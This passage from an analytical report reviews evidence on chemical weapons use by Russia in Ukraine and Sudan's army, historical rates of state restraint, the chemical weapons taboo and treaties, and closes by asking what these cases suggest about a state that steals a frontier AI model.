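The third report, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), describes an incident near Mariivka, a village on the Dnipro river. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian border guard there intercepted an approaching drone's video feed and recognised the power lines across the river, between his position and the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. His commander shot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. It came down and caught fire, and the guards found two gas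 grenades with the wreckage. Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting samples the next day. OPCW staff later interviewed six people, checked the times of messages on their phones, and sent the samples to two laboratories that worked independently. The laboratories found CS or closely related chemicals in both grenades and in the soil and plants beside them, and traces of CS on the drone's frame.

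The OPCW therefore confirmed that the CS was there and that Ukraine had kept proper control of the samples. It did not say who had sent the drone, and it had stressed in its first report that it was not trying to identify the chemical's source. FDD nevertheless wrote that the OPCW had confirmed Russia's use of riot control agents. FDD inferred Russia's responsibility, and the inference is a good one because the drone attacked a Ukrainian post on the front line. Staging the incident would also have required several soldiers to agree on a false story and back it up with messages sent within minutes.

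Together, the three reports cover five incidents, all in the Dnipropetrovsk region. They make Ukraine's wider claims more believable but cannot show how many of those claims are accurate. A formal OPCW investigation could go further, but Arms Control Today explained that a member state must first make a "specific substantiated request". The team that named Syria as an attacker has no general mandate to name attackers in Ukraine.

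### Many incidents, few deaths

Ukraine's counts of alleged Russian chemical weapons use rose steeply at first. *Implications of Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons in the Ukraine War*, a US Army paper (Jimenez and Mariscal-Guzman 2025), cites 465 incidents from the invasion to December 2023 and 4,547 in 2024. Ukraine counted 888 in May 2025 alone. The total had reached 9,905 by July 2025, according to FDD, and Ukraine told the OPCW that autumn that it was almost 11,000. In March 2026 Ukraine reported a total of more than 12,500 (Ukraine 2026).

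These totals imply 300 to 400 incidents a month since the middle of 2025, about half the rate of that spring. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* links to a military count of nearly 400 for February 2026, which fits that range. The attacks may have become less common, or Ukrainian units may have recorded fewer of them. Nobody outside Ukraine audits the counts. Soldiers under fire can mistake smoke for gas, and they may fail to report gas when they have more urgent problems.

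By the autumn of 2025, 2,862 Ukrainian servicemen had sought medical care for symptoms of chemical exposure, about one for every four incidents. Ukraine's statement did not include a death toll. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in July 2025 that at least three Ukrainians had died from chemical attacks, when Ukraine was counting more than 9,000 incidents.

The gas kills so few people because it is mainly used to make them move. In another statement in March, Ukraine (2026) said that Russian drones drop the munitions to force soldiers out of shelters. Jimenez and Mariscal-Guzman add that this exposes the soldiers to conventional attack. They also mention a Russian fighter with a Telegram channel who boasted in December 2023 that gas grenades dropped from a small drone were very effective at drawing Ukrainians out of cover. CS seldom kills in the open air, and a soldier with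 a working mask can often stay where he is.

The low death toll is therefore somewhat misleading. If a soldier runs from a gas-filled dugout and a shell kills him, doctors will record a shrapnel wound. Nobody has published an estimate of such deaths, which could easily outnumber the deaths from poisoning.

### Russia's denials and accusations

Russia denies using chemical weapons and has accused Ukraine of staging attacks. According to TASS, its mission to the OPCW also argued that the technical assistance Ukraine requested does not include interviewing witnesses or collecting photographs, and that the OPCW's reports had misled the world. This objection concerns the OPCW's powers and does not explain how CS got into the grenades.

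Moscow also accuses Ukraine of chemical attacks. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) reports Russia's claim that Ukrainian troops used munitions containing chloropicrin in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Russia says Ukrainian forces have also mined and blown up tanks of ammonia and acids. *Постпред РФ при ОЗХО упрекнул Украину в нарушении конвенции о запрете химоружия* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that in October Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed Ukraine's figures as ephemeral "statistics" and said Russian soldiers were collecting real evidence.

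Tarabrin complains that the OPCW has been slow to send experts to Russia, while Ukraine says that Russia avoids the treaty's verification procedures. Fenin (2026) says in *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, that Moscow expects a visit in 2027. The Russian accusations have much weaker support so far because independent laboratories have tested Ukrainian samples but not Russian ones. The accusations are not absurd, since Ukrainian soldiers also fight enemies in dugouts. But Ukraine depends on Western governments for weapons and money, so it would risk far more than Russia if it were caught.

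### Restraint, erosion or a test?

Russia had Novichok nerve agents in 2018, but no government has publicly shown that it used a nerve agent at the front in Ukraine. In March 2022 President Joe Biden warned that the United States would respond if Russia used chemical weapons there, and that the response would depend on "the nature of the use". Fear of that response may have limited Russia to less lethal chemicals.

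Military usefulness explains Russia's choice of tear gas over nerve agents as well as deterrence does. Russia no longer has its declared Cold War arsenal, Ukrainian soldiers have masks, and Russia can kill with artillery, glide bombs and explosive drones. Tear gas does a job that those weapons do less well. Russia may have had little use for nerve agents, so their absence in Ukraine is weak evidence that deterrence works.

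If Russia were deliberately testing how foreign governments react to chemical weapons, it would probably have moved to deadlier chemicals by now. Syria's government seems to have done this before the Ghouta attack, starting with something mild and moving to something deadlier when nobody reacted. In May 2024 the United States was already accusing Russia of using chloropicrin, and more than two years later there is no public proof that Russia has used anything deadlier. Ukraine reported "acute poisoning by an unidentified toxic substance" in 2025, which might change this conclusion if a laboratory identified the substance.

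The evidence is better described as erosion of the ban. A soldier who boasts on Telegram about using gas grenades does not seem to think he is breaking a taboo or to expect his officers to punish him. If Ukraine's counts are even roughly right, the practice is so common that Russian commanders must know about it. This could have happened without Moscow planning to weaken the ban. Commanders found a use for tear gas, their superiors let them continue, and other armies have watched this go on for years with few consequences.

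The damage to the ban might be limited to tear gas, which many people already think of as a police weapon rather than a poison. Chloropicrin is more worrying because no police force may use it on people. If the American and European findings are right, Russian troops have used it too, and the response was much the same as it was to tear gas.

### Chlorine in Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. According to Kagonye's *Sudan war*, the United States announced in May 2025 that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and it imposed sanctions. The sanctions restricted American exports and government credit. The United States did not publish its evidence.

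Journalists have since supplied much of what is publicly known. According to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the broadcaster France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 13 September. The RSF held the refinery at the time.

In September 2026 two American newspapers published investigations based on leaked material. *Sudan Military Faces Scrutiny Over Chlorine Bombs* (2026), in the *New York Times*, described a secretive unit that made chlorine weapons in 2024, using some chlorine from a civilian water treatment plant. The documents suggest that the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, had direct knowledge of the programme, and that someone tried to erase the evidence after the United States detected it. The *Washington Post* reported signs of a stockpile of 290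 chemical munitions.

The *Post* obtained its material from Middle Eastern security officials. Governments in the region have taken sides in Sudan's war, so whoever leaked it may have wanted to damage the army. More than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts told the newspaper that the material was credible, but cautioned that only access to the sites and witnesses could prove it.

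In a separate investigation, a team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two of them independently described a military aircraft over the al-Jaili refinery, barrel-like objects and a strange smell, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) first reported the team's findings. The team considered the accounts credible and consistent but could not identify the substance or conclude that it was a chemical weapon. Harding (2026) reports in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* that the case over the refinery is "very strong" but circumstantial. Refineries already contain hazardous chemicals, so the clinic's medical records and any remains of the barrels would help a great deal in determining whether the substance came from the barrels.

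Sudan's army calls the allegations baseless and has threatened to sue the *Times*. The government set up a national committee to investigate, but Washington said it could not replace the OPCW. In July 2026 Sudan said it had never meant the committee to replace the OPCW and was ready to cooperate with the organisation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). In October Belgium told Sudan that its replies did not match the seriousness of the allegations, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026). At the end of November, former inspectors and several governments were still waiting for a full investigation.

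If the allegations are true, Sudan's army did much as Syria's did, using a chemical that a government may lawfully own against opponents who could not retaliate with chemical weapons. The attempt to erase evidence would mean that fear of exposure led the army's leaders to hide the attacks but did not prevent them.

### What have sanctions and lost votes achieved?

Western governments have imposed many sanctions on Russia over chemical weapons, but these are hard to separate from sanctions over the war. Jimenez and Mariscal-Guzman count more than 280 people and organisations under sanctions that cover both Russia's chemical and biological programmes and its arms industry. Britain and others sanctioned the Russian troops responsible for chemical defence, according to EPIS Thinktank. Ukraine's monthly counts of reported chemical attacks roughly doubled between 2024 and the spring of 2025, after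 the first American sanctions. They fell later in 2025, but no evidence links the fall to sanctions.

Ukraine also punished one commander by killing him. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who led Russia's chemical defence troops, died in a bomb blast in Moscow in December 2024, a day after Ukraine's security service accused him of ordering the use of banned chemical weapons. Ukrainian officials told reporters the service was responsible. The number of incidents Ukraine recorded kept rising for months afterwards.

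Russia has lost four elections in a row for a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. In the latest, on 24 November 2026, Poland won 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026) reports. Telyashev's *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026) reports Tarabrin's complaint that states with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council.

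Without its seat, Russia can't vote on the Council, where it had no veto. It keeps its vote in the Conference of all members and still sends the Council its accusations against Ukraine. FDD has proposed a harsher step, giving Russia 90 days to comply or lose its voting rights, as Syria did in 2021. Suspending those rights would need two thirds of the votes cast. If every participating state used both its votes in November, 137 states took part and about a third of them supported Russia. Some of Russia's supporters might abstain on a suspension, but the result would be far from certain.

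Sudan will also leave the Council, the body that assesses the accusations against it. It has had a seat and a vote there since 2025. In November 2026 the members approved five African states for the term beginning in May 2027, and Sudan was not among them. allAfrica presents this as a diplomatic setback, but Rwanda, which faces no such accusation, lost its seat at the same time, so ordinary rotation may be part of the reason.

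The OPCW may have fewer resources for either case. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) reports that OPCW director-general Sabrina Dallafior announced that the organisation would freeze part of its work from 1 December because members had not paid their dues.

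## How often have states held back, and what explains it?

The chemical attacks at Halabja, Ghouta and Salisbury are well known, while wars in which states had chemical weapons and did not use them are rarely remembered. A history built from famous attacks therefore makes states look readier to use these weapons than they are. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* correctly notes that chemical attacks have occurred in almost every decade since the weapons appeared, but this leaves out the occasions when a state could have attacked and did not.

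Other errors make states look more restrained than they were. Italy took 60 years to admit that it had gassed Ethiopians, and Iraq's sarin attack near Karbala went unconfirmed for 13 years, so there are probably attacks that outsiders have never heard of. Governments have also attributed nonexistent arsenals to their enemies, which makes it look as if those enemies chose not to use weapons they never had.

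### Which states had the weapons?

Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, compiled an unusually careful list of states with chemical weapons by tracing each allegation to its original source. Many allegations rested on a few official statements, which writers had copied from one another until they were accepted as fact. The political scientists Horowitz and Narang had earlier counted 31 states with chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000. Poor Toulabi found 18 between 1946 and 2010, or 19 with Canada, which destroyed its wartime stock in 1946. The table gives his dates for each state and any known or alleged use in war since 1946.

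| State | Held chemical weapons | Use in war since 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1941–1946 | None known |
| China | Unknown–1997 | None known |
| Egypt | 1963–1974 | Yemen |
| France | Before 1946–1988 | Irritant gas in Algeria |
| India | Unknown–1997 | None known |
| Iran | 1987–1991 | Disputed, against Iraq |
| Iraq | 1983–1991 | Iran, the Kurds, rebels in 1991 |
| Israel | From 1956 | None known |
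| Libya | 1989–2004 | Chad |
| Myanmar | Unknown–1990 | Unverified allegations |
| North Korea | From 1989 | None known |
| Rhodesia | 1977–1979 | Poisoned guerrillas' supplies |
| South Africa | Until 1946; 1987–1993 | Poisoned guerrillas' supplies |
| South Korea | Unknown–1997 | None known |
| Soviet Union/Russia | From before 1946 | Accused over Ukraine |
| Syria | From 1985 | Rebels, from 2012 |
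| United Kingdom | Before 1946–1957 | None known |
| United States | Before 1946–1997 | Tear gas in Vietnam |
| Yugoslavia | 1988–1991 | None known |

Some of these dates are educated guesses. Poor Toulabi warns that the evidence on Egypt could be read in several other ways, and outsiders know almost nothing about how India's programme began. He also counts possession as ending when a state declares its stock and puts it under international supervision, so American possession ends in 1997, although the United States did not destroy its last munition until 2023.

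Far fewer states had biological weapons. Poor Toulabi counts six since 1946, including Iraq, Israel, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States, but could not determine whether China should be included. None is known to have carried out a mass attack with biological weapons in that period. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had programmes large and sophisticated enough to aim for casualties on the scale of a nuclear attack. Most of the other programmes had small staffs and limited aims, such as assassination or sabotage.

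Records for 1918 to 1945 are less complete. Many Western countries worked on chemical weapons between the wars, often with one another's help. Horowitz and Narang list Czechoslovakia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Japan, Poland and Spain as having chemical weapons in 1945, but Poor Toulabi points out that some stocks found in occupied countries may have been German.

### Italy, Japan, Egypt and Libya

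Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and began using gas that December, after an Ethiopian offensive had blunted its advance and cut some of its supply lines. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, describe attacks that continued until April 1936, mostly with mustard gas. The gas was especially effective because most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothes and sandals or went barefoot. By a Soviet estimate, chemical weapons caused 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties, though Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate figures.

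Italy and Ethiopia had both joined the Geneva Protocol. Italy accused the Ethiopians of war crimes and argued that the Protocol did not forbid using gas in response. It sometimes forced captured foreign medical staff to sign statements denying the reports of gas use. The League of Nations, which decided by consensus, did not intervene. Its strongest members, Britain and France, wanted Italy as an ally against Germany.

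Japan used both chemical and biological weapons in China in the 1930s and 1940s. Its army gassed Chinese troops who had little protection. Its germ warfare organisation, usually known as Unit 731 after its best-known branch, killed prisoners in experiments and spread plague and other diseases among civilians. Estimates of the dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands, because epidemics were common in wartime China and nobody could reliably tell which ones Japan had caused. Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970. It made no comparable use of gas against American forces, who could have retaliated with gas.

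Egypt sent troops to Yemen in the 1960s to fight royalist forces. According to CSIS, it used chemical weapons on royalists sheltering in caves as early as June 1963 and eventually launched around 40 attacks. Poor Toulabi thinks most of the weapons probably came from the Soviet Union, perhaps with some from old British stocks. American officials would neither confirm nor condemn the attacks, possibly because criticism would have drawn attention to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. An Egyptian official anonymously admitted the attacks in 1990.

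Egypt fought Israel in 1967 and 1973 without using gas in either war, despite heavy defeats. The Egyptian journalist Mohammed Heikal, relying on a former manager of the chemical weapons programme, wrote that nerve agent shells and bombs were available in 1973 but political leaders decided against using them. If Heikal's source was right, Egypt held back against an enemy that had chemical weapons and probably nuclear ones. A war in which Egypt had gassed people without either kind of weapon had ended six years earlier.

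The Libyan case is less clear. CSIS reports that Muammar Gaddafi used his new chemical weapons in Chad, and most accounts date the attack to 1987. Poor Toulabi finds no Libyan production before 1989. Either Libya was producing chemical weapons earlier than he believes, or the gas came from another country.

### Three ways to count

How often states use chemical weapons depends heavily on the unit of counting, the simplest of which is the state. Of the 19 owners in the table, four (Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria), or 21 per cent, used gas in war in the ordinary sense. Adding the doubtful or lesser cases (Rhodesia, South Africa, France, the United States, Iran and Russia) raises the count to ten, or 53 per cent. Using the inflated list of 31 owners would lower the first figure to 13 per cent, so overcounting owners makes states look more restrained than they were.

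A second way to measure restraint is by years of possession. Poor Toulabi gives usable dates for 15 of the 19 states, which together account for 333 years of ownership between 1946 and 2010. Egypt's use in Yemen from 1963 to 1967 and Iraq's attacks in 1983–1988 and 1991 make up at most 12 of those years, or 3.6 per cent. Libya's attack is not counted because it came before the dataset lists Libya as an owner.

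Ending the data in 2010 favours the restraint claim, because Syria's attacks began two years later. Israel, North Korea, Russia and Syria still count as owners in 2010. Counting all four as owners through 2024 adds 56 years of ownership and up to eight years of Syrian use, which raises the rate of use to about 5 per cent.

A rate of 4 or 5 per cent a year is weak evidence of restraint, because nearly two thirds of the 333 years belong to the Soviet Union, Israel, the United States and France, and in many of those years they were at peace and had no enemy to use the weapons against. It is better to count wars, specifically those against an enemy unable to reply in kind, where fear of retaliation is weakest.

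Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* lists prominent wars in which a state held back although it faced no threat of chemical retaliation: the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. States used gas in other wars: Italy in Ethiopia and in Libya, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen, Libya in Chad, Iraq against Iran, against the Kurds and against the rebels of 1991, and Syria against its own rebels. On this count, states used gas in nine of the 15 wars.

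| Unit | Used | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that owned chemical weapons, since 1946 | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Year of ownership, 1946–2010 | 12 | 333 | 3.6% |
| War since 1918 against an enemy unable to reply in kind | 9 | 15 | 60% |

The 60 per cent figure is rough. Price and Tannenwald chose prominent examples, so they left out other wars in which states held back. Adding Britain's war in Kenya, Israel's in Lebanon and Russia's in Chechnya lowers the rate of use to 50 per cent. On the other hand, counting Algeria and Vietnam as restraint is generous, because French and American troops used irritant gases there to clear caves and tunnels. Also, only six governments account for the nine wars in which chemical or biological weapons were used, and Iraq's accounts for three of those wars.

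The rate of mass-casualty use is lower, at five wars out of 15. Italy, Japan, Syria and Iraq (twice) clearly killed or meant to kill hundreds of people. The toll in Yemen is too uncertain to include. A third is still far above the near-zero rate that the restraint claim implies.

States have shown more restraint against enemies who could reply in kind. Neither side used gas on the battlefield in Europe in the Second World War, in the wars between Egypt and Israel, or in the 1991 war between Iraq and the coalition. The main exception is the end of the Iran–Iraq War. Iran told the OPCW that it had made 24 tonnes of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988, but Iraq went on gassing Iranians, which suggests that a small stock acquired late in a war does little to deter an enemy.

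### What terrorists have done with the same weapons

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in the Tokyo subway the next year, counting victims who died long afterwards. It also murdered at least one man with VX. The sect had thousands of followers, trained scientists and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried several times to attack with germs and toxins, but apparently made nobody seriously ill.

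Islamic State had more resources, yet the Global Public Policy Institute blamed the group for only about seven of the chemical attacks the institute counted in Syria. The group carried out others in Iraq. None of its chemical attacks is known to have killed more than a few people by poisoning.

States have killed far more people with chemical weapons than terrorists have. Even by the lowest count, Iraq's attack on Halabja killed well over a hundred times as many people as all of Aum's chemical attacks combined. One reason is that states can operate on a larger scale. UN inspectors estimated that Iraq's chemical weapons programme employed 1,500 to 2,000 people, including 60 with doctorates, and Iraq had an air force to deliver the weapons. The experts CSIS interviewed judged terrorists a lesser threat than states to the ban on chemical weapons, because they thought terrorists lack technical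 skill, can easily get guns and explosives instead, and are easier for governments to punish.

Aum and Islamic State both used chemical weapons when they had them, whereas most states on Poor Toulabi's list did not use theirs in war, so the death tolls don't show that terrorists are more restrained. This comparison favours states a little, because a terrorist group that acquired a poison and decided not to use it might never be noticed. Two well-known groups are also too few to tell us much about how often terrorists hold back. The death tolls do show that people with the intent but not the means have killed few so far, and that some governments have had both.

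### Why was there no gas war in Europe?

The Second World War is the hardest case for any theory of restraint to explain, because both sides had gas, expected each other to use it, and were willing to kill civilians by other means. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield, but its leaders had no general objection to using poison, since they murdered people with gas in death camps.

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares gas with two other kinds of warfare that governments had singled out as inhumane before 1939: submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of non-military targets. When the war began, the combatants wanted limits on all three. The limits on submarine attacks collapsed soon afterwards and those on bombing later, but the limit on gas survived. Since the same governments faced the same enemies in each case, a general fear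 of retaliation cannot explain the difference.

In each kind of warfare, accidents occurred that one side could have treated as a deliberate breach. Legro proposes that the culture of each armed service, meaning its beliefs about the right way to fight, decided what happened. He thinks three familiar theories fit the events poorly: that war is so confused that accidents are random, that each side strikes first because it fears the other will, and that armies always want to use everything they have.

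If a weapon suits the military's culture, officers emphasize the enemy's provocation and the advantages of escalating. If it does not, they accept that accidents were accidents, keep quiet about evidence that might inflame opinion, and try to reassure the enemy. Gas suited neither side's preferred way of fighting. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for three outcomes at once. However, three kinds of warfare and two countries are a small sample, and it is easier to describe a military's culture once one knows what the army did.

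Germany also had more ordinary reasons for not using gas. Legro (2000) explains in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that many of Germany's newest agents were not in deliverable form when the war began. Quick victories with conventional forces then made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials ran short. He adds that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the armed forces.

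Price and Tannenwald report near-agreement among historians on three causes of restraint: mutual threats of retaliation, revulsion reinforced by public opinion and the Geneva Protocol, and armies that were not ready for chemical war. They argue that the revulsion partly explains the other two. Armies were unready because decades of legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation kept governments from using gas, yet they went on bombing cities even though they were certain to be bombed in return, so something besides the expected damage must have set gas apart.

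That argument is persuasive about the threats but less so about readiness. The German shortage of raw materials had nothing to do with morality, and an army that is winning with tanks and aircraft has little reason to invest in gas. Stigma probably made it easier for officers to neglect a weapon that many already found inconvenient.

### Is gas just a poor weapon?

ACOUP's *Collections* (2020), an essay from a military history blog, gives the bluntest version of the low-value argument, that states gave up chemical weapons for the same reason they gave up bombing from airships: "they don't work, at least within our modern tactical systems." The qualification is important because most of the people states have gassed since 1918 were not fighting within such systems. They were lightly armed and badly protected, and many were civilians.

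Gas can be very useful against such people. Mustard gas helped turn the war in Ethiopia in Italy's favour, where it wounded and demoralised soldiers and disrupted troop movements. O'Brien and Stein (2018) argue in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons* that the Syrian attacks also had a military purpose, disputing the claim that the government had no reason to carry them out. Price and Tannenwald add that military establishments have often rated gas highly, and that soldiers have never agreed that it is useless.

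It is hard to tell whether states hold back because chemical weapons have little military value or because they fear retaliation. Both explanations usually predict attacks on the same victims, since people without masks seldom have chemical weapons of their own. Cases where the predictions differ are therefore the useful ones. For example, fear of retaliation can explain why Iraq did not use chemical weapons against Israel in 1991, but low military value cannot.

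Neither explanation fits the American campaign against Japan well. Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, where, according to Price and Tannenwald, gas would have been enormously effective. American forces used flamethrowers instead. Japan had gas and was using it in China, so Price and Tannenwald go slightly too far when they say there was no threat of retaliation. Until May 1945, Washington also had to consider that Germany might respond in Europe. After Germany surrendered, the threat of retaliation was much weaker, but American forces still did not use gas. This is some of the best evidence that the stigma mattered by itself.

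### How strong is the taboo?

The political scientist Richard Price is the best-known defender of the view that a taboo restrains states, but he does not think the taboo follows naturally from how gas kills. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he says that people once argued that gas was more humane than bayonets and shells, and that nobody argues this now. The American Legion's *The World's Red Line* attributes the change to moral campaigners, a growing tradition of non-use, some lucky timing and power politics.

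Changes in how governments talk about their attacks support Price's history. In 1936 Italy tried to conceal its use of gas but also offered a legal defence of it. Half a century later Iraq refused to admit anything, even as the evidence grew. Price thinks such denials actually helped the taboo, because they implied that no government could defend using gas.

The taboo was also weaker in some regions than in others. Duck of Minerva's *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) argues that after the First World War governments quietly tolerated the use of gas outside the industrialised world, and that the weak reaction to Iraq in the 1980s followed this pattern. They extended the ban through the CWC only afterwards. According to CSIS, states then went 20 years without using chemical weapons before Syria began in 2012. That is a long gap compared with the earlier record, but it is also about what one would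 expect if Iraq was disarmed and no other state with chemical weapons faced a serious revolt.

Surveys can also test whether ordinary people sincerely hold the taboo. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) describes a study of Americans that used list experiments. Researchers using this method randomly divide people into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group's list includes an extra, embarrassing statement, in this case about using chemical weapons in war. The difference between the two groups' average answers shows what share of people agree with that statement, without revealing who does.

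About 10 per cent of Americans said openly that they supported using chemical weapons, and about another 15 per cent supported it privately but would not admit it when asked directly. The hidden share ranged from 10 to 17 per cent across three experiments. So about a quarter of the public supports use, and more than half of those people hide it. Leaders therefore face a public that mostly objects, and even people who don't object feel pressure to pretend they do, as one would expect with a social rule. But a government that frightened its citizens enough might find more support than ordinary polls suggest.

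*Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) reports a study that showed Americans descriptions of military strikes in which the number of civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon varied at random. Deaths had the largest effect on people's answers, but the weapon mattered even when the other features stayed the same. People liked cyber attacks best, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. The word taboo implies that people object to a weapon even when the death toll is equal, and such an objection is hard to explain by low military value.

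The taboo against chemical weapons may stem partly from unpleasant experience of gas, as well as from law and moral argument. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) examines the views of American troops in the Pacific during the Second World War. Those who had experienced tear gas in basic training were less likely to support the use of chemical weapons.

None of these surveys measured the views of rulers like Saddam Hussein or Bashar al-Assad, who could not be voted out. Public feeling can restrain a ruler only if the public, or a foreign government that cares about its own public, can punish the ruler for ignoring it.

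### Rulers who fear revolt

Most theories of why states want these weapons focus on foreign enemies. Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013) summarises Gregory Koblentz's theory of regime security, which holds that governments lacking legitimacy may also want them for use against their own people. The theory predicts that the most dangerous owner is a ruler who fears revolt more than invasion.

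Iraq and Syria fit the theory well, as do Rhodesia and South Africa, where white minorities governed black majorities. Poor Toulabi describes two small programmes meant to kill opponents, carry out sabotage and fight guerrillas, who received poisoned food and clothing. When majority rule approached, both outgoing governments shut their programmes down, partly to hide them from the public and keep them out of their successors' hands. A government that regarded the weapons as protection against foreign attack would have had more reason to hand them over to its successors.

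The theory does not cover the gas attacks by Italy, Japan, Egypt and Libya, which all took place abroad, in wars of conquest or intervention that did not threaten the government at home. In both these four cases and the domestic ones, the victims could not retaliate, which is a simpler explanation and accounts for more of the attacks.

Regime insecurity also does not always lead to use. As Yugoslavia began to break up, its generals hurriedly closed their chemical weapons programme. When an uprising began in Libya in February 2011, Gaddafi still had about half of his declared mustard agent and a few hundred filled munitions that the OPCW did not know about. He was overthrown and killed that year without using any of them. NATO aircraft were attacking his forces for most of the war, so he may have feared a harsher intervention or been unable to organise a chemical attack. Koblentz's theory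 is a good guide to which rulers might want gas for use at home, but whether they use it seems to depend on how they expect foreigners to respond.

### How much credit do the treaties deserve?

The strongest evidence that institutions restrain states is the number of arsenals that no longer exist. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared chemical stockpile. The OPCW (2023) then announced that it had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, 72,304 tonnes in all. Poor Toulabi finds no proven case of a state starting a chemical weapons programme since the 1980s, but his data end in 2010 and so exclude the later accusations against Sudan.

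The timing suggests that the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) caused some of this. The United States, China, South Korea, India, South Africa and France all ended their programmes when they signed or ratified the CWC, or while governments were still negotiating it. India's diplomats had said for years that it had no chemical weapons, and in 1992 it signed an agreement with Pakistan that repeated the denial. In 1997 it declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent under the CWC, though American intelligence had not been sure that it had any.

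The BWC did much less than the CWC to make states disarm. Poor Toulabi finds no state that gave up biological weapons as a direct result of it, though he thinks it may have discouraged others from starting programmes. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and the Soviet Union joined while expanding its programme. Inspections could explain the difference, since only the CWC has them, but the two treaties also dealt with different weapons at different times.

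Sceptics reply that states gave up what they no longer wanted. A celebratory editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the American stockpile "obsolete". The countries that stayed out of the CWC also fit this view. Four had not joined by 2023, and three of them, Egypt, Israel and North Korea, appear on Poor Toulabi's list of owners. Egypt refuses to join until Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its government evidently sees some value in keeping the chemical option.

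The reply is weaker for some of the states that did join. In 1987 France announced a plan to rearm with new nerve agent weapons, so it presumably did not consider them useless, but it suspended the plan the same year because a treaty seemed near. South Korea gave up its stock even though North Korea was able to produce chemical weapons in bulk. South Korea had American protection, but the threat from the North would have given it an obvious excuse to wait. The prospect that others would disarm under inspection seems to have changed what both governments were willing to do.

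The treaty achieved less with the states that valued the weapons most. Syria joined under threat of attack and cheated, and Russia kept its Novichok agents. Any country with a sizeable chemical industry could start making the weapons again, but it would need time to produce them, fill them and train troops to use them. Lack of preparation was one reason gas stayed out of the Second World War in Europe.

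## Do these cases tell us what a state would do with a stolen AI model?

There is no public evidence that any government has stolen a frontier AI model and used it to kill people, so predictions about what a government would do with one have to rest on comparisons. Chemical and biological weapons are a natural comparison because governments have held them for a century, promised not to use them and sometimes used them anyway. The comparison also matters in practice because AI companies must decide which thieves to spend money on stopping.

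### Who relies on the restraint claim?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the clearest AI version of the restraint claim. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is the founder of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They argue that superpowers will deter one another, because a state that sought to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. This threat, they write, "constrains the intent of superpowers". For "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, they recommend denying access by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights.

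Hendrycks and colleagues list rival states among the main dangers of AI and warn that AI might produce weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. But the threat of sabotage they discuss is aimed at a state that is building an overwhelming AI system, not one that already has a model and wants to use it in an attack. They argue for guarding model weights to keep them from rogue actors. Neither policy is designed for a superpower that steals a model.

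Sabotage would also be a weak remedy after a theft, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. A thief could keep copies in several places, and rivals would have to find them all.

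### Which thieves do the developers plan to stop?

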